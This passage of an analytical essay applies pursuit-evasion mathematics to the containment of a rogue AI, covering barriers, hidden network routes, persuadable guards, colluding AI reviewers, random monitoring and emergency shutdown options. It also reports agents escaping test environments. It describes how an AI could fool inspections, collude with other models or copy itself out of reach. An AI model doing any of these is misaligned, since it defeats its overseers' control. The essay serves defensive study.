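A barrier meets the second condition if it allows nothing, or if it allows only a short list of actions already known to be harmless. Neither kind requires anyone to predict what the program will do, just as a cop who blocks the only exit from a room doesn't need to know where in the room the robber will run.

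Melo and colleagues describe a barrier of this kind. A second program, the judge, checks each output of the AI and replaces any that it rejects with a harmless dummy. If the AI hasn't finished after a fixed number of steps, the barrier stops it, so nobody has to know whether it would have stopped by itself. Stock exchanges have a much cruder version, the circuit breaker, which halts trading when prices move too far, whatever the trading programs are about to do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mention in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that regulators introduced circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse in which automated trading may have played a part.

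A strict barrier makes the AI less useful. Complete isolation would be safest, but it would give up the AI's benefits. The more varied the outputs people want, the more the judge has to understand, and Melo and colleagues consider defining the judge the main practical difficulty. Their guarantee also covers only one output at a time. An AI agent works in a loop where each action affects the next, and many steps that look harmless separately can do harm together. The undecidability theorem therefore doesn't rule out containment, but a barrier that avoids the theorem still has to block every route out and recognise any harm that reaches it.

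### Moves outside the rules

A winning strategy covers only the moves that the rules allow, so the second premise is doubtful if a clever enough evader can find moves outside those rules.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Zweibelson's *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Their argument doesn't depend on knowing how the AI would win. A beginner who plays a top chess engine can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves. In chess, the beginner at least knows which moves are possible, but nobody has a complete list of what is possible in the world. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to the Aztecs when the Spanish arrived. Aztec commanders could not have planned for guns, however carefully they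 prepared their defence.

The games show how much one such move can matter. On a line of 30 nodes, the number of cops needed to catch a robber rises from one to ten if he can jump over them. Defenders who don't know that he can jump will send one cop, and even if she follows her strategy perfectly, it is only guaranteed to catch a robber who can't jump.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people should limit an AI's power, meaning its ability to change its environment, and that intelligence is only one source of power. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, the chess program AlphaZero taught itself the game in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they could learn on real roads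 only as fast as safety allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can control an AI without first giving it human values, and that such control doesn't look particularly hard. They also expect the gap in ability to be smaller than Yudkowsky and Soares do, because people will have AI tools of their own.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tried to measure how much outside limits slow down a more intelligent agent. The agents in his simulation make discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. An agent's intelligence, β, is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of picking one at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses would lead to progress, the chance that the next test succeeds is

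β + (1 − β) × r

Suppose one hypothesis in ten would lead to progress. An agent with β = 0.9 then succeeds in 91 per cent of its tests, while an agent with β = 0.1 succeeds in 19 per cent, so the first makes progress 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage grows as good hypotheses become rarer, but can never exceed a factor of nine (0.9/0.1).

Compulsory approvals reduced the advantage much further. In a simulated digital environment, the more intelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as the other, but only 2.8 times as fast when ten of the 100 hypotheses required slow authorisation. The same delay lengthens the faster agent's total time by a larger proportion. For example, if two agents would take 10 and 86 days, making each wait another 32 days reduces the ratio from 8.6 to 2.8. Slow experiments also set a minimum time for every agent. When each test took 100 times as long, even an agent that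 always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time instead of 9.4.

The simulation can't settle the dispute with Yudkowsky and Soares, however, because its agents always wait for approval. Luuk counts getting around an approval step as gaining control, which he treats separately from intelligence. The upper limit of nine also follows from his definitions, in which intelligence affects only the choice of the next test and β can't exceed 1. His results show how much a working barrier slows a cleverer agent, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a clever enough agent will find a way around the barrier.

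Luuk accepts that a sufficiently intelligent system with enough knowledge and access could exploit flaws in existing infrastructure. He also thinks the protection is weaker in purely digital work, where nothing physical slows the tests. Narayanan also concedes an exception in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), where he stands by the view of AI as a normal technology unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves.

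Both sides can therefore agree that an AI can't think its way past a limit that really binds it. They disagree about how many of the limits people rely on are like that. The time a drug trial takes probably binds, since no amount of intelligence makes patients' bodies respond sooner. A password system or a company's approval process is less likely to, because people designed it and may have overlooked something.

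### A route missing from the map

The third premise is that the defenders' map omits nothing of this kind. Let G be the network on the map, and suppose the real network has one more link, e. A winning strategy for G succeeds against every robber who keeps to the links in G, but it is not guaranteed to work against one who uses e.

Suppose 100 machines are linked in a line, numbered 1 to 100. Two flying cops who can't see the robber can search the line by taking turns to land on the next machine, starting from machine 1. But if a hidden link joins machines 20 and 80, the robber can run from 80 to 20 once both cops have moved past 20, and from there to any machine behind them. When the cops land on machines 99 and 100, they believe they have searched everything, but the robber could be on any of the other 98.

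If the cops know about the link, it costs them very little. A third cop stands on machine 20 while the others search the line. The same method works on any network. If k flying cops can win on G, then k + 1 can win after the defenders add e to their map, because the extra cop can guard one end of it throughout. In terms of treewidth,

treewidth of G with e added ≤ treewidth of G + 1

because adding one end of e to every bag of a tree decomposition makes each bag at most one node larger. One known link therefore costs at most one cop, while one unknown link can leave almost the whole network unsearched.

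Defenders who know that there may be one hidden link, but not where it is, can still guarantee that they catch the robber. On the line, the third cop stands on machine 1 while the other two search the rest, then on machine 2 while they search again, and so on. In at least one of these 100 searches, she is at an end of the hidden link, so they are sure to catch the robber by the end of that search. If there may be three hidden links, three extra cops can try every group of three machines, but this could take 161,700 searches. If there is no limit on the number of hidden links, the defenders need one cop per machine to be certain of catching the robber.

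Cops who can see the robber's route do better, because he reveals a hidden link each time he uses it. They can then send another cop to guard one end of it and start again. With three hidden links, he can surprise them at most three times. They are still guaranteed to catch him, but this doesn't limit the damage he can do before then.

In 2026, AI models found routes of this kind in cryptography. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately discovered weaknesses in some cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so the hidden link was there before anyone found it. The Record reported that month that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use.

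This is evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view that AI can find moves people have missed, even in a field where experts make their reputations by looking for weaknesses. But the defenders found these weaknesses with their own AI, reported them to the US government and kept the methods secret. The companies say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public. Skill at finding hidden routes helps whichever side searches first, and Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that others besides American laboratories are searching.

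AI agents have also escaped the environments that developers built to test them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In December, Reuters reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

These escapes are especially strong evidence against the third premise because a test environment is one of the easiest networks to map. The developers build it themselves, decide what to connect to it and can inspect it before the test begins. Defenders who miss a route there are likely to miss more on the public internet, which many organisations have built over decades.

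OpenAI said in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face hack. In the games, a defender can sometimes react late and still contain the agent. Bernstein and colleagues' devil makes up for seeing the angel late by building his walls further away. Developers who may notice an escape late would likewise need another barrier further out, one that the agent couldn't cross the same way it crossed the first.

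### Barriers that need replacing

In the angel problem, the squares that the devil removes never come back. Suppose instead that each one returned after 1,000 turns. The devil removes one square per turn, so he could never have more than 1,000 missing at once, and keeping a wall of that length would take all his moves. In general, if a wall has L squares and each lasts T turns, the devil has to make

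L / T

repairs per turn just to keep it standing. The fourth premise overlooks this cost when it assumes that barriers hold by themselves.

A mathematical discovery can weaken cryptography everywhere at once, because many organisations use the same algorithms. Defenders then have to replace those algorithms before others can exploit the weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their systems to newer standards over several years, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. The new standards, designed to resist quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and don't share these weaknesses. Switching to them can't restore the secrecy of messages that someone has already intercepted and stored.

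Matthew Green, a cryptographer, saw an advantage in this timing even before the December announcement. In a comment from July that Willison (2026) quotes, he argued that this was the best time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing its older algorithms. New algorithms that survived attacks by AI would deserve more confidence. He made an exception if AI defeated all the hard mathematical problems that cryptographers rely on, or if the world turned out to be "Minicrypt". This is the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo's name for a world where people who already share a secret key can communicate securely, but strangers can't safely agree on one in public.

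Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published the same month, describes how researchers used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. The HAWK attack shows that new barriers can have hidden flaws just as old ones do, but a flaw is far easier to fix if it is found before people depend on the barrier.

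Capture may not be final either, because an AI is software, and deleting one copy leaves any others running. If the AI has copied itself, the defenders have to clear every place a copy might be. If it is still spreading, containing it is more like stopping a fire than trapping a single runner, and the defenders have to build barriers much faster.

### Defenders who change sides

In the theorems, a cop may be slow or blind, and a robber may even destroy her, but she never decides to help him. The fifth premise assumes that the people containing an AI will never decide to help it either.

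In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered an "oracle", an AI that can act on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous, partly because it could manipulate the people who talk to it. Even complete physical confinement is little use if the AI can persuade a guard to release it.

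The idea is older, and Yudkowsky had tested it informally. In 2002 he played a confined AI in typed conversations with two people whose task was to refuse to let him out, and both gave in. He later played three more games for higher stakes and won one. He has never published the conversations. Five games are very little evidence about what a superintelligence could do, but they suggest that being determined to refuse is not always enough.

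One response is to limit what the AI can tell its guards. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, suggested in 2012 that a confined AI should answer only yes or no. Twenty such answers can convey at most 2²⁰ (about a million) different messages, far fewer than one page of text can. The restriction makes persuasion harder but also makes the AI much less useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about the rapid arrival of superintelligence, objected that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, with no pressure to reach the highest level possible. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that biology doesn't fix human ability, because people improve it with training and tools, including AI. They explain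 in some detail why trained forecasters may already be close to the limit of what is possible, but they say much less about why the same should be true of persuasion.

Even if they are right, the fifth premise is still in doubt. Human fraudsters and spies already turn some people against their employers. An AI no more persuasive than these humans could also succeed, particularly if it could try to persuade many guards at once.

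Suppose a barrier has several posts, and the AI gets out if it wins over the guard at any one of them. If each guard has a 1 per cent chance of giving in, independently of the others, a barrier with ten posts has a 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent, chance of holding. With 100 posts, this falls to 37 per cent. In the theorems, adding a cop never makes the robber harder to catch, but here each extra post that needs a guard gives the AI another chance to get out.

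If each post has two guards who must both agree before anyone can open it, the chance of failure at each post falls to one in 10,000, and the barrier with 100 posts holds with a probability of 99 per cent. Two guards help this much only if they decide independently. If both would accept the same false story, or if both are copies of the same AI model, the second guard may add almost no protection.

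Defenders also have to act together, even if none of them changes sides. The cryptography finding provides some evidence that they can. In the *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which Anthropic published on 2 December, eight companies supported the US government's call to adopt the new standards as soon as possible, including direct competitors such as Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. But this was a fairly easy case, because every company wants to protect its own systems and none had to give up an advantage over the others. Agreeing to shut down a profitable AI system would be much harder.

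Rivalry can also make persuasion easier, because a guard who would never release an AI for its own sake might do so to keep a rival from winning. Zweibelson, who writes about military strategy, imagines an American superintelligence in 2030 that asks for unrestricted access to the country's defence systems. It gets control by arguing that only it can stop a Chinese superintelligence from destroying the free world, which is a plausible line of reasoning.

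### Starting in time

The sixth premise matters because starting positions can decide who wins, as they do when lions chase an equally fast man in the open plane. Defenders who start late may also be unable to contain a fire on a three-dimensional grid.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders to have plenty of time. They think AI creates risks when people deploy it, and that a capability takes long enough to go from development to wide use that there are many chances to intervene. The escapes of 2026 suggest that intervening at deployment would be too late. The agents that escaped reached other organisations' systems from test environments, so containment has to be in place before testing begins.

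If an AI escaped, people might still try to cut off its electricity, computers and money. Zweibelson dismisses this as a hope that old strategies will still work in a new situation. The plan is reasonable if the AI depends on supplies that the defenders control. It fails if the AI has copied itself to computers that the defenders don't know about, or whose owners refuse to switch them off. The plan also does more harm as hospitals, banks and power companies come to rely on the same computers as the AI.

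Luuk sets out a combination of conditions that would be enough for a rapid catastrophe. In simplified form, it requires an AI that

- is superintelligent,
- already has the knowledge it needs or can acquire it quickly,
- can quickly turn that knowledge into control of something dangerous, and
- quickly misuses that control.

Defenders can block this path by making any one of the conditions false. Slow experiments, for example, could keep an AI from quickly learning how to build a new weapon, but an AI that already has the knowledge can skip the experiments. In one version of this, which Luuk calls a "disaster waiting to happen", something capable of causing a catastrophe already exists behind a narrow authorisation barrier, so the AI only has to get past that barrier and doesn't have to build up resources outside first. Defenders would have to disconnect such equipment, or protect it much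 better, before an AI that could exploit it exists. Even that would leave slower paths open, because Luuk's conditions are sufficient for a catastrophe but not necessary.

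## Which structural advantages human institutions have

An AI that escaped from its developer would still need computers that people own and electricity that people supply. The developer would also have had the chance to record, copy and test it beforehand. How much these advantages help depends on features that also decide pursuit games, such as the layout of the network, what each side can see and how early the defenders start.

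### Few places to run

Even a large network is easy to search if the evader can stay in only a few places. Suppose a network has a million machines, but an AI can run on only 500 of them. Defenders who check all 500 at once don't need to know how the machines are linked. The AI may have left a dormant copy on an ordinary disk, but that copy does nothing until someone loads it onto suitable hardware.

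The largest AI models run on specialised chips, most of them in data centres. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest one operating in September has a capacity of 946 megawatts. That is enough to power nearly half a million chips at about 2 kilowatts each, including the equipment around them. Nobody can hide a site of that size, and its operator can switch it off.

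Chip making is even more concentrated. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the most advanced AI chips. Stopping production would deny new chips to an escaped AI, though it would keep any it already had. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is doubling every nine months. If total AI computing power grew at the same rate, about 60 per cent of the total a year from now would come from chips that nobody has made yet.

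Defenders also have to know where the existing chips are. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want governments to track high-end AI chips. They expect states to deter one another from racing for dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Sabotage is easier when a project needs an enormous building.

This bottleneck weakens as models become cheaper to run. Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If the number of chips needed fell at the same rate, matching a model that needs 1,000 of the best chips would take 77 chips a year later and six the year after. The number probably falls more slowly than that, because some of the drop in cost comes from cheaper chips.

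Some developers also publish their models for anyone to download, and nobody can recall the copies. The best of these models are only some months behind the strongest ones. Concentrated hardware therefore helps defenders most against the newest and largest models, and only until smaller machines can run equally capable models.

### How hard the internet would be to search

If an AI can run on ordinary machines, defenders have to search the network. Catching a visible robber of unlimited speed takes one more flying cop than the network's treewidth, so measuring the treewidth of real networks shows how many searchers defenders would need. Maniu, Senellart and Jog (2019), in *An Experimental Study of the Treewidth of Real-World Graph Data (Extended Version)*, estimated the treewidth of 25 networks, some with millions of nodes.

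Nobody can calculate the exact treewidth of networks this large in practice, so Maniu and colleagues calculated a range for each. For the upper limit, they removed nodes one at a time, choosing nodes with few neighbours or with neighbours that already had many links to each other. Before removing each node, they added any missing links between its neighbours. The treewidth is at most the largest number of neighbours any node has just before they remove it. On a ring this number is two, which agrees with the three flying cops a ring needs.

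The lower limit on treewidth came from densely linked parts of the network. If every node in some part has at least d neighbours within that part, the treewidth is at least d. Merging neighbouring nodes never raises the treewidth and often reveals a denser part, which raises the limit.

The table adds one to their limits to give the number of flying cops.

| Network | Nodes | Flying cops needed |
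|---|---|---|
| US power grid | 4,941 | 11 to 19 |
| Roads of Paris | 4,325,486 | 56 to 522 |
| Gnutella, a file-sharing network | 65,586 | 245 to 9,375 |
| Web pages, from Google | 875,713 | 622 to 17,572 |
| Wikipedia | 252,335 | 1,008 to 19,877 |

The Wikipedia network needs at least about twice as many cops as the Paris network, even though the Paris network has 17 times as many nodes. Roads and power lines seldom cross and mostly join nearby places, whereas a web page can link to any other page. Many of the networks have a dense core surrounded by a tree-like fringe. A few cops can trap a robber who stays in the fringe, so he does better in the core.

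An AI doesn't travel along links between web pages, so the last two rows only illustrate how hard a network is to search when its links can go anywhere. *Treewidth and Hyperbolicity of the Internet* (de Montgolfier, Soto and Viennot) measured the internet's actual connections in 2011. For maps of the links between whole networks, such as those of telephone companies, the lower bound on treewidth ranged from 63 to 236. For a map of about 192,000 routers, the machines that pass traffic along, the treewidth was at least 372, roughly that of a square grid of similar size.

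One of the maps has a core of networks so well connected that an attacker who removed any 85 networks would still leave more than half of the core in one piece. All of these figures are minimums, because the maps are old and miss many links, and extra links can raise the treewidth but not lower it.

Each of the few hundred cops would have a very demanding job. On a map where each node is a whole network, guarding one node means controlling everything that passes through an entire company's network. The company has to stop all of its traffic or recognise the AI's, which may be encrypted and look like anyone else's. The defenders may need even more cops if the AI has copied itself, and they would also need more if they couldn't see where it was.

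The same measurements are more encouraging for a company that searches only its own network. AT&T's network had 9,430 routers on the map and a treewidth of 18 to 26, so 27 flying cops would be enough to catch a single visible evader there. Defenders could cut the links between companies and have each one search its own network, but nearly all the companies would have to act together.

### Options against an AI that has already spread

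Cutting the internet into pieces is one of three emergency measures that RAND, an American research organisation, has examined. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) asked what the United States could do alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect, against an AI that had spread across the world's computers and threatened human survival. He left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which work better when defenders know where the AI is.

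The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 explosions. A building with metal walls and no windows weakens the pulse tenfold, and data centres may have similar protection. The explosions would also look like the start of a nuclear war. The pulses could wreck power grids, which might harm people's ability to fight back more than it harmed the AI.

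Shutting down the internet removes the links between machines instead of the machines themselves. The easiest target may be the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. It depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States. If all the root servers stopped, most lookups would probably fail after a day, when stored copies of the records expired. But an AI could store the numerical addresses and do without the names.

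Alternatively, defenders could make the largest network operators stop announcing routes for traffic, but most of these operators are probably outside the United States. Defenders could also disconnect cables and the exchange points where networks meet. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables, active or planned. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic but leave many slower routes open.

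Slower routes would hinder an AI's spread more than its communication. A one-terabyte model file takes 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second and nine days at 10 megabits per second, but a short message telling existing copies what to do would arrive almost at once even at the slower speed. A partial shutdown could therefore slow the AI's spread considerably without stopping its copies from working together. It would also take away the network that people would want to use to organise their own response.

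The third option is to release other programs against the AI. Some would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up computing power the AI could otherwise use. Others would find the AI and delete it. This resembles the self-spreading vaccine in Enright and colleagues' game, except that a capable AI might take machines back.

The hunting program would have a clear advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the escaped AI would have to steal what it used. But to keep up with the AI, the program might need so much freedom that people lost control of it too. Vermeer considers such programs more promising than the other two options but highly speculative. He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, which makes it more important to prevent an AI from spreading in the first place.

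### Many reviewers of few kinds

People outnumber any AI developer's staff by millions to one, and developers can run as many AI reviewers as they can afford. In the games, though, extra pursuers help only if they follow a suitable plan, such as Garcia and Bopardikar's rule for dividing the work among pursuers.

Human institutions already coordinate this way through procedures, such as requiring one person to write a payment order and another to approve it. When AI systems do the reviewing, the main worry is that they might help the AI they are supposed to watch. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people can prevent this even if every system involved is far more capable than they are.

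He thinks collusion is easiest when a few similar systems deal with each other repeatedly and can expect favours in return. Developers can avoid these conditions by training systems separately and for different purposes, giving them different information, and clearing their memories between tasks. They can also reward a system for exposing errors or deception by the others. A successful conspiracy then has to include every system that could expose it.

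Suppose each of 50 reviewers has an 80 per cent chance of joining a conspiracy, and a single refusal is enough to expose it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them join is 0.8⁵⁰, or about one in 70,000. But if the reviewers are 50 copies of one model and see the same information, they will probably all make the same decision, so the chance stays close to 80 per cent.

Models that really differ from one another are harder to obtain than extra copies of one model. In late 2026, the strongest public models come from only three companies, which use similar methods and much of the same public text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both gave wrong answers on one set of tests, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, well above chance. Larger and more accurate models tended to share more of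 their errors, even when different companies had made them.

Shared errors limit how much extra reviewers can help. If each reviewer misses 10 per cent of harmful actions and their errors are independent, three reviewers together would miss one in 1,000. But if 2 per cent of harmful actions exploit a weakness that all the reviewers share, no number of reviewers can bring the miss rate below 2 per cent. An AI that knows about the weakness can use it every time, as KataGo's attackers did.

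A dissenting reviewer also helps only if someone can tell that it is right. An AI might accuse honest reviewers to discredit them, so people need evidence they can check themselves. Checking is easiest when a reviewer can point to something definite, such as a line of code that opens a hidden connection. It is much harder when reviewers disagree about what an action will lead to months later.

### What defenders can see

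Unlike the cops in the games, who cannot copy the robber, AI developers can copy a model, return the copy to the same starting point and see what it does when they change one detail. They can do this as often as they like, and they can record everything the model writes and every tool it uses. After a model attacked a real software project during a test in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) replayed the situation with different instructions to see which ones affected the model's behaviour.

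AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Developers often have one AI model review another's actions and written plans, because people can't read everything themselves.

A monitor helps defenders see what an AI is doing only if it can interpret what it observes. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), models' written reasoning is becoming less informative about what they are doing. Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected.

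Defenders who can't examine everything closely can still examine a random sample, as long as the AI, like the hunted rabbit, can't learn their choices in advance. Suppose inspectors examine a fraction q of an AI's actions and recognise a harmful one with probability r when they examine it. If the AI's plan takes m harmful steps, then

chance of catching at least one step = 1 − (1 − q × r)^m

If defenders inspect 5 per cent of actions at random and have an even chance of recognising a harmful one, they catch a 50-step plan 72 per cent of the time but a one-step plan only 2.5 per cent of the time. Random inspection is therefore much better at stopping a slow build-up of resources than at stopping a single irreversible action. Defenders have to check every irreversible action, such as sending a copy of the model outside the company.

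The formula assumes that the AI behaves the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting it. If it can tell an inspection from ordinary use, it can wait to misbehave until no one is inspecting, and the inspections may find nothing however many there are. The danger comes from correct guesses rather than suspicion alone, since an AI that always suspected a test, and behaved well whenever it did, would never misbehave. Defenders therefore benefit from making tests and ordinary use look the same. For example, they can inspect a random share of real work after it is done, when the AI can no longer change what it did.

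### Building before the barrier is needed

Conway's devil can stop an angel with a wall only if he starts building far enough ahead. For institutions, the condition is that the warning they get must be at least as long as the time they take to build:

warning time ≥ building time

They can meet it by building faster, starting earlier or slowing the AI down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced an attempt to slow AI down. Anthropic, which he runs, had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Amodei called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

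But the median estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments during the delay, and its competitors haven't stopped.

The defenders gain the full six weeks if the barrier is better security around Anthropic's own next model, because it only has to be ready before that model exists. If the barrier has to protect society from any company's models, they gain only the two or three days. Even six weeks is short for a large project such as replacing a company's cryptography.

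Extra time also helps only if people use it to build something. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' abilities to working on safety. The pause adds time, and the extra safety researchers speed up the building.

Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training each new frontier model before using it in their own AI research, so that AI can't speed up its own development too quickly. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might automate AI research. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The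 effect is limited because researchers keep using the previous AI model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse.

Amodei has argued that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but 126 days is only about a third of a year. Lifland thinks that even two years would be too little, and that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the slowdown would probably require an international agreement. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate one.

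Defenders can also prepare without slowing AI down. In one of RAND's 2025 *Infinite Potential* exercises, players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their most important needs was to find out who or what was behind the attack, because the right response to other countries depended on the answer. They also stressed abilities and backup systems that a government has to create before the crisis. Vermeer similarly argues that negotiating an agreement between countries from nothing would take too long in an emergency, but governments that already had a plan could act together within hours or days.

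### One route or every route

Defenders are at a disadvantage when they have to block every route and the AI needs only one, but the number of routes can overstate the difficulty. Suppose a laboratory has 100 machines, each linked to the same three gateways, and each gateway leads to 100 machines outside. That gives 30,000 routes from a machine inside to one outside through a single gateway, but three guards, one at each gateway, can block them all.

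Karl Menger proved in 1927 that, for any two nodes without a direct link between them, the smallest number of other nodes that blocks every route equals the largest number of routes that share no nodes except those two. In the laboratory, both numbers are three. Defenders can therefore concentrate on the gateways and ignore most of the 30,000 routes, provided they know about every link.

A similar rule applies to the steps of a plan. If an AI has to complete ten steps, and defenders have an independent 30 per cent chance of stopping each one, the plan succeeds less than 3 per cent of the time, because defenders need to stop only one step. But if the AI can try 100 separate plans like this, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one succeeds.

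Now suppose all 100 plans begin with the same step, such as getting out through a gateway, and the defenders have a 99 per cent chance of stopping each attempt. If the AI gets one attempt, its chance of success is at most 1 per cent, however many plans it has for what comes next. If it can keep trying without anyone reacting, it has a 63 per cent chance of getting out within 100 attempts. A strong bottleneck therefore gives defenders the advantage only if they notice a failed attempt and stop the AI before it tries again.

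Hardware can be an especially useful bottleneck because the AI has to keep using it. An evader that slips past a guard has escaped that guard, but an AI that can run only in large data centres remains within reach of whoever controls their power supply, which gives defenders more chances to correct an early mistake.

Once capable models run on ordinary computers, that bottleneck is gone, and defenders may have to protect whatever an AI could attack. The forum post *hardening against ai takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a RAND paper that is optimistic about protecting American infrastructure from a future superintelligence. If such protection worked, it would also stop people from using an obedient AI to do the same damage, and it would hold even against models that anyone can download. But it puts most of the burden back on the defenders, since a power grid, a water supply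 and a bank each need their own protection. They can do less only where many kinds of attack depend on the same few systems, and those are the ones to protect first.
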